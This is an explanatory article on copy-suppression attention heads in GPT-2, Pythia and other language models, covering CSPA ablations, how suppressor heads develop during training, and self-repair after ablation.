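Each row now stands for a token the model is predicting, and each column for a token in the text. An entry measures how strongly a prediction of the row's token draws the head's attention to the column's token. For 95.72% of tokens, the largest entry in the row was the diagonal one. A prediction of "love", for example, draws more attention to "love" than to any other token in the vocabulary.

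This result is harder to interpret in GPT-2 small because the model uses tied embeddings, meaning the same matrix reads tokens in and scores possible next tokens. The vector for "the next word is love" is therefore closely related to the vector for "the current word is love". A head that matched each word with its own earlier occurrences, regardless of what the model was predicting, could produce the same strong diagonal.

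McDougall and colleagues controlled for this by using vectors from E on both sides, so that the query represented a current word instead of a prediction. This made the match much weaker, and the median token's rank in its own row fell from first to between 60th and 80th. Head 3.0, one of the duplicate-token heads from the previous section, shows the reverse pattern, with a median rank of 2 for current words and about 1,900 for predictions. This supports the claim that head 10.7 responds to what the model is about to output, while head 3.0 responds to the current word.

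### An ablation that keeps only copy suppression

A head can follow a rule for most of the vocabulary and also do other things. To estimate how much of head 10.7's effect comes from copy suppression, McDougall and colleagues deleted everything else from the head and measured how much of its effect remained. They called this method copy-suppression-preserving ablation, or CSPA.

CSPA places two restrictions on the attention-weighted sum that makes up the head's output. The OV restriction projects the vector from each earlier token onto that token's own direction in the unembedding matrix, and keeps the projection only if it points against that direction. The head can then lower "love" by attending to "love", but it can affect other words only through overlap between their directions and that of "love". The QK restriction ranks the earlier tokens by how strongly the model is predicting them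 at the current position, according to the logit lens. It keeps the contributions from the top 5% and replaces the rest with averages. In "All's fair in love and", the vector from "love" is kept, but reduced to the part that lowers "love".

The researchers then compared the model's output probabilities before and after. Their measure was the KL divergence,

D(π ‖ π′) = Σᵢ πᵢ log(πᵢ / π′ᵢ)

where πᵢ is the original probability of token i and π′ᵢ is its probability after the change. The divergence is zero if nothing changed. They averaged it over OpenWebText for CSPA and also for ordinary mean ablation of the head's direct effect, which removes copy suppression along with everything else. The share of the head's effect that CSPA keeps is

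1 − D_CSPA / D_mean

The share would be 0% if CSPA disturbed the output as much as removing the head does, and 100% if it didn't disturb the output at all.

| Restriction on head 10.7 | Share of effect kept |
|---|---|
| QK only | 95.2% |
| OV only | 81.1% |
| Both (CSPA) | 76.9% |
| Both, in the 1% of cases where removing the head matters most | 88.1% |

The claim that copy suppression is this head's main function comes from the 76.9% figure. The bottom row strengthens the claim, because the rule fits best where the head has the most influence.

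The QK restriction is fairly loose. In a passage of 1,000 tokens, it lets the head read from 50 and leaves the amount of attention on each unchanged. The 95.2% result shows that most of the head's effect comes from strongly predicted tokens, but not that the prediction determines how much attention each one gets.

McDougall and colleagues applied CSPA to the other heads in the last three layers, and many kept more than 50% of their effect. Head 10.7 still scored highest, but its 76.9% is less impressive than it would be against a baseline of zero. The score also depends on the measure. When they used the change in loss instead of the KL divergence, CSPA kept 82% of the head's net effect, but helpful and harmful changes cancel in a net figure. Measured by the absolute change at each position, CSPA kept only 45%, rising to 73.3% in the most extreme percentile. Part of the reason is that the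 KL divergence gives little weight to tokens that were already unlikely. A head can change the score of an improbable word, and so the loss when that word is correct, while hardly affecting the divergence.

### What sets the head off

The evidence about head 10.7's target is much better than the evidence about its trigger. The idealised QK test uses only the unembedding vector of a single token as the query, while real queries come from a residual stream that contains much more.

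McDougall and colleagues ran a stricter test in which they recalculated the head's attention to each token using only the part of the stream that lies along that token's unembedding direction, and left the head's output circuit unchanged. If predictions in this simple sense determined the attention, little should have changed, but only 25% of the head's effect survived. The researchers then allowed for variants of the same word and fitted a separate scale and offset for each token in the vocabulary, which raised the figure to 61%. Of 6,000 cases, 57 still differed noticeably from the normal model. In 39 of those, the head attended most to a capitalised word, which suggests that the test missed some suppression of proper nouns rather than a different kind of behaviour.

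Idealised keys also fail to reproduce the head's attention fully. In the cases where the head was most useful, its attention to the tokens it attended to most averaged 0.21. Replacing those tokens' keys with the idealised versions reduced this attention by a median of 0.09.

Something in the stream besides the unembedding direction also helps direct the head. In the name sentences, this other part of the name movers' output matters slightly more than the part along "Mary". Both parts tend to matter in the same cases, which is evidence against a separate function, but the researchers could not say what the other part represents. In their blog post, McDougall and colleagues call this the project's main limitation. They had long believed that the unembedding direction was the main input, because every experiment supported this until they changed the query directly.

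The unembedding direction has a causal effect of its own. As the researchers added more of the "Mary" part of a name mover's output to the negative heads' queries, the heads attended more to "Mary", so the trigger is graded. But McDougall and colleagues state that they can't predict when the head will act in a given text, or how strongly.

### Random sequences and false statements

Earlier work on induction heads had found some heads in larger models that do the opposite of induction. If "Barack Obama" appears early in a text and "Barack" appears again later, such a head attends to "Obama" and makes the model less likely to predict it. McDougall and colleagues suspected that these anti-induction heads were performing copy suppression. Induction heads predict "Obama", which is already in the text, so a copy-suppressing head would lower that prediction. Anti-induction would then be one case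 of a more general behaviour, which looked specialised because researchers had tested it on a narrow task.

The researchers tested heads from several model families on repeated sequences of random tokens and on the name sentences, scoring each head by how much it lowered the token that other heads were copying. Among heads with positive scores on both tasks, the two scores were strongly correlated, and head 10.7 ranked first on both. Sequences of random tokens have no grammar or meaning, so a head that lowers the copied token there cannot be using the details of a sentence about Mary and John. The correlation is weaker evidence about how the other heads work, because the researchers traced the full mechanism only in head 10.7.

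Ortu and colleagues had interpreted the same heads differently. They gave GPT-2 prompts such as "Redefine: The official language of Australia is Indonesian. The official language of Australia is", and measured how often it gave the true answer instead of repeating the false one. They found that heads 10.7 and 11.10 favoured the true answer, and suggested that the heads do this by suppressing false statements. In *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025), Campregher, Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment. They multiplied the two heads' attention to the false word by a constant, and counted the true answers across 10,000 prompts.

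| Attention to the false word, multiplied by | True answers out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 65 |
| 1 (normal) | 412 |
| 2 | 1,377 |
| 5 | 5,032 |
| 10 | 5,274 |
| 100 | 70 |

Strengthening random heads in the same layers by moderate amounts had little effect. This confirmed that the two heads matter, but they could be suppressing either false statements or copying. A head that suppresses false statements should leave true ones alone, while a head that suppresses copying should lower the probability of any statement the model is about to repeat, including true ones.

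To tell these apart, Campregher and colleagues replaced the false word in each prompt with the true one, so that copying gave the right answer. Strengthening the heads now made the models less accurate. GPT-2's accuracy fell below 90% at five times the normal attention and below 70% at ten times. Pythia-6.9B, a larger model in which they strengthened a different set of heads, also fell below 70% at ten times, and mostly produced "the" or "also" instead.

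The heads also don't retrieve facts. In 62% of the GPT-2 prompts, the true answer was part of the subject's name, so the model could get it by copying a different word. At ten times the normal attention, GPT-2 gave the true answer in 71% of these prompts but only 23% of the others. In 45% of the others, it gave neither the true nor the false answer. Suppressing a wrong word helps only if another part of the model has already ranked the right word second.

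These heads respond to something closer to "the model is about to repeat this" than to falsehood. On prompts where the only thing to copy is false, they can look like a natural lie detector or fact checker. Testing them on true statements as well shows the difference, because they suppress copying of those too.

### How far the motif extends

Head 10.7 remains the best-documented case. In a 2023 preprint, McDougall and colleagues ran the QK test on every head in GPT-2 medium. The two heads that stood out most were among the three that most suppressed the correct name in the name task. In a later study of coloured objects, Merullo and colleagues found that a negative head in the same model did something similar, but more weakly. It put a little attention on the colour words and on an answer given earlier in the prompt, and most of the rest on the first token.

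McDougall and colleagues also found weaker cases of copy suppression in Pythia models with up to about 7 billion parameters. Those models use separate matrices for reading and scoring tokens, so copy suppression doesn't depend on tied embeddings.

The evidence is weaker for Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023. In the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions, McDougall and colleagues found heads that lower tokens the model is about to copy in ordinary text, but their direct effects on the logits were much smaller than those of the heads in GPT-2. Some of the Llama 2 heads did not do this on repeated random tokens. The researchers think that models with more heads may spread the suppression across them. In the name task, they found no division between heads that raise the right name and heads that lower it, so Llama 2 seems to solve that task differently. When they compared the heads' outputs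 with the unembedding directions, no head in the larger models gave as clean a result as head 10.7.

The usual tests could also miss specialised suppressors. Campregher and colleagues sorted their prompts by the type of answer and found that some heads in Pythia-6.9B act in opposite directions on different types. Head 24.5 favours the false word when the answer is a place and the true one when it is a language. Its average effect over the whole dataset is close to zero, so a search based on averages would miss it. In GPT-2, the important heads varied between types in strength but not in direction. This fits the idea that heads are more specialised in larger models, although two models from different families aren't enough to establish a trend with size.

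A method that doesn't start from whole heads has also found this pattern. In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a substitute for the attention layers of the smallest Pythia model used here, which has 160 million parameters. The substitute approximates each layer's output with about 6,000 small units, of which only 64 are active at any one token. Each unit can write in only one direction. One unit in layer 8 attends to the subject of the sentence and lowers it. The substitute is useful because it can separate jobs that a full attention head may combine.

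*Copying Before Suppression* examined a head in the same model, also in layer 8. In GPT-2 small, negative heads such as 10.7 attend mainly to "Mary" and lower the right answer. The Pythia head attends to the second "John" and lowers the wrong answer, which helps the model. Both could follow the same rule if the earlier layers of the two models are copying different names. But the Pythia head might instead respond to the repetition itself, and its attention and output alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

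Researchers have also used the term for a mechanism that lacks one of the three steps. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025), a study of very small models that sort lists, describes pairs of heads that attend to the same tokens, where one head copies the tokens and the other suppresses them. The two heads work in parallel, so the suppressing head can't receive the copying head's output or respond to its mistakes. It counteracts copying in a fixed way instead of responding to a prediction. When the researchers replaced the suppressing head's output with its average, the result changed only slightly.

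Published tests for copy suppression appear to cover no models newer than 2023. The closest evidence from newer models concerns negation, where a model has to move away from an answer it would otherwise give. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) reports that attention in the middle layers sometimes lowers words related to the negated one. If the prompt rules out "Europe", attention may lower "Europeans" and "european". More often, the same layers build up a representation of the alternative, which the researchers conclude plays the larger part.

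*How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) studied individual heads in Gemma 3, a family of open models that Google released in 2025. Using 1,540 pairs of prompts with and without a negation, the researchers reset five heads in the 12-billion-parameter model to their outputs from the prompt without it. This shifted the gap between the original answer and the alternative by 21.4% on a normalised scale, compared with an average of 2.1% for random sets of heads. Resetting five heads in the 4-billion-parameter model shifted the gap by 29.5%, compared with 12.0% for random heads.

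One of the five, head 31.13, looks most like a suppressor. Resetting only what it reads from the answer's own tokens made the original answer about 14% more probable and the alternative about 3% less probable. The effect on the original answer is real but small. The negation could make the head write against the answer, as head 10.7 would, or just copy it less. In either case the trigger is a negation in the prompt, so these experiments show that heads in newer models help to lower a word, but they don't test whether a prediction of that word triggers them.

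### Trimming a prediction or switching it off

Whether head 10.7 counts as an off-switch depends on how far the copied word leads the other candidates. In "All's fair in love and", "love" leads only slightly, and the head changes the model's top choice. In the name sentences, the head lowers the score of "Mary", but "Mary" still ranks first.

On the false-statement prompts, GPT-2 gave 65 true answers out of 10,000 when the two negative heads' attention to the false word was set to zero, and 412 when it was normal. The heads therefore changed the outcome in about 3.5% of the prompts. The share was larger when copying was harder. When Campregher and colleagues worded the first sentence differently from the second, normal attention raised the number of true answers from 506 to 2,186 in one combination, or by about 17% of the prompts.

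The Pythia heads in *Copying Before Suppression* have a stronger influence on their task. In the 160-million-parameter model, replacing the selected head's output with its average reduced the logit difference by 2.66, out of about 3.8. The right name still scored higher than the repeated one in 78% of prompts, down from nearly all. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the reduction was 1.59, and the right name still scored higher in 99% of prompts. Removing the head alone therefore changes the answer in up to a fifth of prompts in the smaller model and hardly ever in the larger one.

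The mechanism may explain why suppression falls short against a strong prediction. Head 10.7 lowers a word's score by roughly its attention to the word multiplied by a fixed number. A stronger prediction draws more attention, so the head subtracts more, but attention can't exceed one, which limits how much it can subtract. Each attention head that promotes the word has the same limit on its attention, but several can act together, as the three name movers do, and their combined effect can outweigh that of head 10.7.

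Head 10.7 also isn't very selective about when it suppresses a word. McDougall and colleagues found that in ordinary text it lowers the loss on average, but raises it at almost as many positions as it lowers it. This is common among heads in the last layers, and it makes sense for a small adjustment that helps on average over millions of predictions, but a safety mechanism has to be right in each particular case.

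Amplifying these heads, as Campregher and colleagues did, can make their correction strong enough to determine the model's answer, but the amplified heads also suppress correct answers that appear in the prompt. Even at the best setting, GPT-2 gave the true answer for only about half of the original prompts, and at a hundred times the normal attention it almost never did.

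## How and why suppressing heads form during training

Head 10.7 in GPT-2 small raises the loss at almost as many positions as it lowers it, and in the sentences about Mary and John it makes the right answer less likely. Training still produced it, along with similar heads in other models. McDougall and colleagues don't know why, but in an appendix they offer three theories they call speculative and suggest a test for each.

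### Three theories

One theory is that negative heads curb overconfidence, which is close to Wang and colleagues' guess that they hedge against confident mistakes.

Another possible explanation is that these heads correct naive copying. Most words are more likely to appear in a text that has already used them, so predicting repeats in early layers can improve accuracy a lot. A later head could then remove those predictions where they are wrong. In McDougall and colleagues' example, "All's fair in love and war", earlier layers predict a second "love" after "and", and a later head suppresses it.

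The remaining theory is that negative heads could form to cancel a side effect of tied embeddings. Tied embeddings give the current word's vector a high score against itself, so without some correction the model would tend to predict the current word again.

Tied embeddings can't fully explain copy suppression, because the Pythia models don't tie their embeddings and still show a weaker form of it. Tying might explain why the strongest negative heads that McDougall and colleagues found were in GPT-2 small and Stanford's retrained versions of it, which all tie their embeddings. Copy suppression doesn't require dropout either, a technique that switches off random parts of a network during training, because the Pythia models were trained without it.

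The words that head 10.7 suppresses least, such as "of" and "the", fit all three theories. Their unembedding vectors are short, so the model may predict them less confidently, and they get only a small score against themselves. Seeing "of" once also doesn't help much in predicting whether it will appear again, so there is no naive copying to correct.

McDougall and colleagues also distinguish the reason a head forms from the way it helps the finished model. For example, head 10.7 suppresses both a word and closely related words, but it may have started suppressing the related words long after it first became useful. Evidence from a finished model therefore can't establish why the head formed.

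### Entropy and calibration

The evidence for the overconfidence theory comes from two measurements on the finished GPT-2 small. The first is entropy, which is low when the model concentrates its probability on a few words and high when it spreads it out:

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

McDougall and colleagues calculated the entropy of the model's output with and without each head's direct contribution. Most heads lower the entropy, as one would expect of components that help narrow the model's prediction to one word. Head 10.7 is the clearest exception, and the negative heads 11.10 and 8.10 also stand out.

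The second measurement is calibration. A model is well calibrated if the words it gives a 70% probability are right 70% of the time. The researchers plotted the model's accuracy against its stated probability and compared the deviation from perfect calibration with that of a model that is always completely certain. The score is 1 for complete overconfidence and 0 for perfect calibration. To find a head's effect, they removed its direct contribution, measured the change in the score and reversed the sign.

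According to the figure caption, head 10.7 decreases overconfidence and most other heads increase it. But according to a sentence in the accompanying text, the model goes from overconfident to underconfident when head 10.7 is removed. Removing a head that decreases overconfidence should make the model more confident. The sentence is the same in the 2023 and 2024 versions, but it probably reverses "over-confident" and "under-confident", since the caption is consistent with the entropy result and with the paper's overall claim that the head improves calibration.

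Neither measurement is strong evidence for one theory over another. In the invented example from the first section, subtracting 0.5 from the score of "love" raises the entropy from 0.71 to 0.83, whatever the reason for the subtraction. A head that formed purely to correct copying would also lower many leading predictions and make the model less overconfident as a side effect. McDougall and colleagues accept that the calibration result may be incidental. They suggest looking at earlier stages of training to see whether negative heads appear when other heads start to copy.

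### A stage at which models prefer the repeated name

In *Copying Before Suppression* (2026), Tejas Dahiya and Cole Blondin tested Pythia models on sentences like the one about Mary and John. Each Pythia model comes with 154 checkpoints, which are copies saved at different points in its training. Across these checkpoints, they counted how often the right name scored higher than the repeated one. They also trained a 160-million-parameter model and saved it every 50 steps around the critical period.

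Early in training, the Pythia models did worse on the task than random guessing, which would be right half the time. Accuracy fell to 0.317 in the model with 160 million parameters, 0.293 in the one with 410 million and 0.363 in the one with 1 billion, then rose to nearly 1 as training continued. The low point came at step 2,000 of 143,000 in the two smaller models and at step 1,000 in the largest.

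The 160-million-parameter model's general ability improved throughout, so tracking only its loss would not have revealed the problem. Its loss on a fixed sample of its training text fell from 3.73 at step 1,000 to 3.14 at step 2,000 and 2.96 at step 3,000.

At the low point, the 160-million-parameter model gave the repeated name a probability of 0.024 and the right name 0.012, so it favored the repeated name only relative to the right one. In nearly 99% of prompts, its top prediction was neither name. Accuracy also fell below chance in all nine other 160-million-parameter runs that Dahiya and Blondin examined, which used different random seeds, data orders or starting weights. On 34 hand-written sentences with varied grammar, accuracy at the low point was only 0.029.

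### Copying starts before suppression

To find the cause, Dahiya and Blondin looked for heads that were making the early model worse. They used one set of prompts to select 21 of the 144 heads in the official 160-million-parameter model, then tested those heads on another set. They replaced each head's output at the final word with its average over prompts in which no name was repeated. This raised the logit difference by 0.80, and the same procedure raised it by 0.29 and 0.38 in the two larger models. At 160 million parameters, none of 200 comparison sets of heads with similar attention and output raised it by more than 0.06. The gap was much smaller in the model they had trained themselves, where the best comparison set raised the logit difference almost as much as the selected heads did.

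These heads copy the name they read. When the researchers changed only the name that the heads received from the first mention, they supported the new name instead. In the 160-million-parameter model, the new name's logit rose by 2.3 and the repeated name's fell by 2.0.

Dahiya and Blondin then traced back through the checkpoints of the 160-million-parameter model to follow head 8.9, the suppressor that ablation had identified in the finished model.

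| Training step | Attention to the repeated name's second mention | Direct contribution to that name's logit |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.047 | −0.005 |
| 1,000 | 0.021 | −0.016 |
| 2,000 (lowest accuracy) | 0.0088 | −0.034 |
| 3,000 | 0.849 | −1.338 |
| 5,000 | 0.692 | −4.590 |
| 143,000 (end) | 0.934 | −6.220 |

The head was almost inactive when the model was most often wrong. A thousand steps later, it put most of its attention on the repeated name, but its effect on the name's score was still less than a quarter of its final size. The head's attention pattern and the strength of its output therefore seem to develop at different rates. The head in the 410-million-parameter model developed similarly, except that its attention to the name later fell from 0.722 to 0.336 while its contribution became more negative, going from −0.246 to −2.105.

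### Moving the finished head into the early model

Thousands of other parts of the model change over the same period, so the timing alone doesn't show that the suppressor helps to end the bad stage. Dahiya and Blondin tested whether it does by copying the head's query, key, value and output weights from the end of training into the same head at the low point, leaving every other weight as it was. The early model then ran normally, so the transplanted head received whatever the early layers produced.

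The table shows the logit difference in each case, with accuracy in brackets. The last row shows the opposite experiment, in which the researchers replaced the head's output in the finished model with its average.

| Model | 160M | 410M | 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | −0.753 (0.317) | −0.702 (0.293) | −0.543 (0.363) |
| Early, with the finished head | 0.849 (0.687) | 1.876 (0.893) | 0.984 (0.810) |
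| Finished | 3.790 (near 1) | 3.093 (near 1) | 3.226 (near 1) |
| Finished, without the head | 1.131 (0.78) | 1.337 (0.90) | 1.634 (0.99) |

At 160 million parameters, the transplant raised the logit difference by 1.60, closing 35% of the 4.54 gap between the early and finished models. It closed 68% of the gap at 410 million parameters and 41% at 1 billion. Transplanting eight randomly chosen heads together closed no more than 11% at any size.

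Multiplying the early head's output by 16 left the 160-million-parameter model's accuracy at 0.363, still well below chance, so the early head wasn't just a weaker version of the finished one. The early model lacked a head that read the right position and wrote the right output. The early layers must already have supplied enough information about the repeated name, in a form the finished head could use, because the transplant worked.

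The finished model usually preferred the right name even without the head. By then it had other ways to get the answer, including heads that raise the right name's score. When Dahiya and Blondin transplanted eight of those heads along with the suppressor at 410 million parameters, the share of the gap closed rose from 68% to 88%. Whether the suppressor counts as an off-switch therefore depends on the stage of training, since it can reverse the early model's preference in most prompts, but the finished model hardly depends on it to choose between the two names.

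### Is it copy suppression?

Dahiya and Blondin chose the suppressor head by its effect, so a large effect in the removal test is partly due to selection, although the transplant is a separate test. Choosing the head this way also doesn't establish whether a prediction of the name triggers it, as copy suppression in the strict sense requires.

The head depends on information about the repeat from the start of the model. Replacing the first MLP's output with its output from a prompt without a repeated name lowered the fully trained head's attention to the second mention from 0.93 to 0.68 in the 160-million-parameter model. Almost all of this effect passed through components between the MLP and the head. Those components could be signalling that a name has occurred twice, or they could be predicting that name, in which case the head would be performing copy suppression.

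Tigges and colleagues looked for copy suppression in Pythia more directly, using the ablation that McDougall and colleagues had designed for head 10.7. They found heads that met their threshold for copy suppression, but these lower the prediction of the repeated name, whereas the negative heads in GPT-2 small lower that of the correct name. They attribute this to earlier heads in Pythia predicting both names strongly, after which the suppressing heads lower the one that occurs more often. Unlike the name movers, the suppressing heads don't rely on the S-inhibition heads for their signal. But the threshold was low, accepting heads for which copy suppression accounted for more than 10% of the effect. In GPT-2 small, many ordinary late heads exceed 50%.

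### Why copying might come first

The order of events favours the naive-copying theory, at least for these Pythia heads. Copying was already doing harm at step 2,000, and the suppressor became active by step 3,000. The overconfidence theory fits less well, because the model gave the repeated name a probability of only about 2% at that point, and lowering such a small probability does not improve calibration. This isn't decisive, because all of the training text shapes a head and the model may have been overconfident elsewhere. There is also no comparable record of how head 10.7 developed, so it could have formed for a different reason.

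Dahiya and Blondin did find the same order in two of Stanford's GPT-2 models, which tie their embeddings. At step 1,500, both models preferred the repeated name, and replacing the output of the head that later became the suppressor (a different head in each model) changed the logit difference by only about 0.002. By the end of training, the same replacement lowered the difference by 1.93 in one model and 1.51 in the other.

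They can't say why copying develops first. Suppression may only become useful once there is something to suppress, or the order may come from the training data. Some of their smaller experiments show that the data alone can produce this order. They trained tiny transformers on sequences of three symbols. In at least 90% of cases, the right output was the last symbol. In the rest, the last symbol repeated the first, and the right output was the middle one. In all ten runs, accuracy on these exceptions fell below chance at some point in training. A model that learns the common rule first will get the exceptions wrong until it learns those too.

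The frequency of the exceptions matters. In another experiment, Dahiya and Blondin mixed sentences like the one about Mary and John into Wikipedia text. When these made up 5% or 15% of the training sequences, accuracy on new names fell below 0.5 and then recovered to about 0.9. At 30% accuracy did not dip, and without them the models never learned the task. Two other models, trained only on ordinary web text, came to prefer the repeated name but never strongly preferred the right one. None of these experiments examined how individual heads formed, so they don't show that suppressors develop in Pythia for the same reason.

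The same sequence doesn't appear in every task. Dahiya and Blondin gave the models prompts that state the capitals of two countries and then ask for the first one again. Accuracy fell to 0.083 at step 3,000 and later reached 0.917. A head that suppresses the competing capital in the finished model had almost no effect during the dip. They found no such reversal in a test of subject-verb agreement.

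All the models with a traced suppressor are small. Pythia models with 6.9 and 12 billion parameters also fell below chance at step 2,000, to 0.323 and 0.420, but the researchers didn't trace individual heads in them. The official Pythia checkpoints around the dip are 1,000 steps apart, too far to determine exactly when a head changes.

### Heads that change jobs

In 2024, Tigges and colleagues followed the heads of Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters through training. Name movers appeared after 2 to 8 billion tokens, and copy-suppression heads appeared over roughly the same period, though their speed and strength varied between models. This is compatible with the later study, because 1,000 steps of Pythia's training cover about 2 billion tokens, a short gap on that scale. Tigges and colleagues also report that performance generally doesn't decline once a model starts to learn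 a task. This doesn't conflict with the dip, which comes before that improvement begins.

Their most useful finding for anyone who hopes to control a model through these heads is that the heads don't keep the same function throughout training. In the 160-million-parameter model, head 4.6 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion, a tenth of the way through training. Other heads took over, and the model's performance stayed stable. Across the models they analysed, name movers and copy-suppression heads together continued to account for more than 70% of the heads' direct effect on the answer, even as the individual heads in those roles changed. Dahiya and Blondin saw a related change in the 160-million-parameter model, where the group of copying heads harmed the model early in training but eventually began to help it.

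A suppressing head found at one checkpoint may have a different role, or none, after further training, so researchers would need to retest it after every update to the model.

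## What happens when part of a suppressing circuit is removed

When Wang and colleagues removed all three name mover heads in GPT-2 small at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, even though these heads copy "Mary" to the output in the sentences about Mary and John. This is self-repair, in which later components make up for the removal of an earlier one within the same run. The weights stay the same, but some later components depend on the name movers' output and behave differently when it is missing.

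### Two kinds of head that make up the loss

Wang and colleagues repeated their path patching after the removal to see which heads now affected the answer. The two negative heads, 10.7 and 11.10, worked against "Mary" less than before, and 10.7 now contributed slightly towards it. Several heads that had contributed little now contributed most. The researchers called eight of these heads "backup name movers", although they admit the cutoff was arbitrary and the group is mixed. Four behave much like name movers, two attend equally to both names and copy both, and the other two attend mainly to "John".

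McDougall and colleagues separated the two causes by measuring how much every attention head after the name movers contributed to the logit difference before and after the removal. They then divided each head's change by the total change across all these heads. The two negative heads accounted for 39% of the repair. Without the name movers' prediction of "Mary", these two heads have less to suppress, so they subtract less from the logit for "Mary".

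Backup heads respond in the opposite way. They raise the score of a name they attend to, but they attend less to a name that the name movers are already copying. McDougall and colleagues found this pattern in the weights by combining each name mover's output matrix with the later heads' attention matrices and testing 141 names. The name movers therefore also suppress the backup heads by turning those heads' attention away from "Mary", and removing the name movers lifts that suppression.

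The trigger for this inhibition is unclear. Strengthening the "Mary" direction in the queries, which makes the negative heads attend to "Mary", had no consistent effect on the backup heads, so the backup heads must respond mostly to something else that the name movers write.

### Proportional suppression compared with a switch

Suppose a copying head adds 3 to a word's logit, and a later suppressor subtracts a third of whatever the copier added, leaving a net increase of 2. Removing the copier also stops the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 2, although the copier's direct contribution was 3. The difference of 1 counts as self-repair, even though the suppressor added nothing to replace the copier.

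A suppressor that works as a switch could give the same result. The table compares the proportional suppressor with one that subtracts 1 when the copier adds more than 1.5, and 0 otherwise.

| Copier adds | Proportional suppressor | Net | Switch | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −1 | 2 | −1 | 2 |
| 2 | −0.67 | 1.33 | −1 | 1 |
| 1 | −0.33 | 0.67 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The top and bottom rows are identical for both suppressors, so comparing only the intact model with complete removal can't distinguish the two suppressors. That requires turning the copier down in steps.

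The proportional suppressor resembles negative feedback because it measures a quantity and reduces it. But it comes after the copier, so it corrects the running total without changing the copier.

A suppressor can also act on a prediction that an earlier suppressor has already weakened. Head 11.10 comes one layer after 10.7 and also performs copy suppression. It subtracts less when 10.7 has already lowered the predicted word, and more when 10.7 is removed. In the invented example, a second suppressor that subtracts a third of the remaining 2 leaves 1.33. Without the first suppressor, the second subtracts a third of the full 3 and leaves 2. Removing the first suppressor therefore raises the total by only 0.67, even though its direct contribution was −1.

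McDougall and colleagues tested this by cutting head 10.7's effects on later components while leaving its direct effect on the output in place. Head 11.10 could then no longer respond to 10.7's suppression, so the two heads together should suppress too much. The model's loss rose, but only about half as much when the researchers left the connection between the two heads intact. The connection made little difference to the KL divergence, which they did not expect.

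### Evidence that the response is graded

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the name-mover experiment in GPT-2 small, removing the heads in steps. Removing all three name movers lowered the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29. The direct contribution of the eight backup heads grew as the researchers removed more name movers, from 0.57 in the intact model to 1.68 with all three gone. When they removed all three but held the backups at their normal outputs, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57, so the backups' response causes part of the repair. The backups were already partly active in the intact model, since they contributed 0.57, although the paper describes them as dormant.

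Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair is the release of an opposition that was there all along. They studied four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, on a task of judging statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers set these core neurons to values on a scale λ, where 1 is the normal value, −1 is the value on a matching statement with the opposite answer, and 0 is halfway between. They then measured how much each of 81 later components contributed to the right verdict, and fitted a straight line:

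E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is the part of the component's contribution that doesn't depend on the core neurons, and γ measures how strongly the component responds to them. A negative γ makes the component a counterweight, which opposes the verdict less as the core signal weakens. A positive γ makes it a relay, which passes the signal on. γ differed reliably from zero for 68 of the 81 components, and 52 of those were counterweights. The researchers had selected components that write words related to truth or falsity, so this ratio may not hold for the rest of the model.

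They fitted the lines at three values of λ and tested them at two values in between. The lines explained 65% to 91% of the variation at those two values, depending on the model. A switch would have produced a flat stretch and then a jump. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads they could test on the name task followed a line, and all seven were counterweights.

These results favour the proportional account, but both studies average over prompts, and averaging can hide a switch that acts at a different point on each prompt. The response is also linear only within the normal range of the core neurons' values, and it levels off when researchers push them further.

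### Self-repair in other models

Wang and colleagues guessed that self-repair came from dropout, which trains a model to work with some of its parts disabled. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) showed that dropout isn't necessary for self-repair, which they called the Hydra effect. They found it in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family, trained without dropout, as the model completed 1,209 factual prompts.

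In one example, researchers replaced the output of attention layer 18 with outputs from other prompts. Attention layer 20 then raised the answer's score more than before, and several later MLPs lowered it less. These two responses correspond roughly to the backup heads and negative heads in GPT-2 small. Together they restored about 70% of the lost score across the middle layers, where repair was strongest. The MLPs accounted for more of the repair when the removed layer was deeper. After removals at layer 23 of 32, almost all of the repair came from MLPs lowering the score less.

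McGrath and colleagues studied whole layers on one kind of prompt. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed single attention heads on general text, in models such as GPT-2, Pythia and Llama. They defined self-repair as the change in the correct word's logit minus the change in the removed head's direct contribution. For the invented copier, this is −2 − (−3) = 1. Many heads in later layers showed some repair, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly from word to word, even for the same head. Sometimes the repair exceeded the loss, so the model predicted better without a head that had been helping.

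Part of the repair came from a few neurons in the last MLP that had been cancelling some of the removed head's output. In Llama-7B, the single most important neuron made up at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined. The important neurons changed with the text. For one head in the smallest Pythia model studied, no neuron ranked among the ten most important in more than 16% of cases.

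Normalisation also made up for part of the loss, without involving a suppressor. A head that supports the leading prediction tends to write in the same direction as much of the residual stream, so removing it makes the stream shorter. The final normalisation then divides by a smaller number, and the remaining logits grow. Suppose the correct word has a logit of 10, of which the head supplied 0.5, and removing the head shrinks the divisor by 2%. The new logit is 9.5 / 0.98, or about 9.69, so the loss is 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that normalisation made up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average in many layers.

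Normalisation's share of the repair depends on the experiment. On the true-or-false task, it explained at most 4.5% of the response that Ahmad and colleagues checked. They had swapped one normal neuron value for another, which doesn't necessarily shorten the residual stream. On the name task, Gong and colleagues held normalisation fixed in GPT-2 small, and the backup heads still kept about 80% of their increase in importance, so normalisation can't account for most of the repair there.

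### Cancellation in ordinary runs

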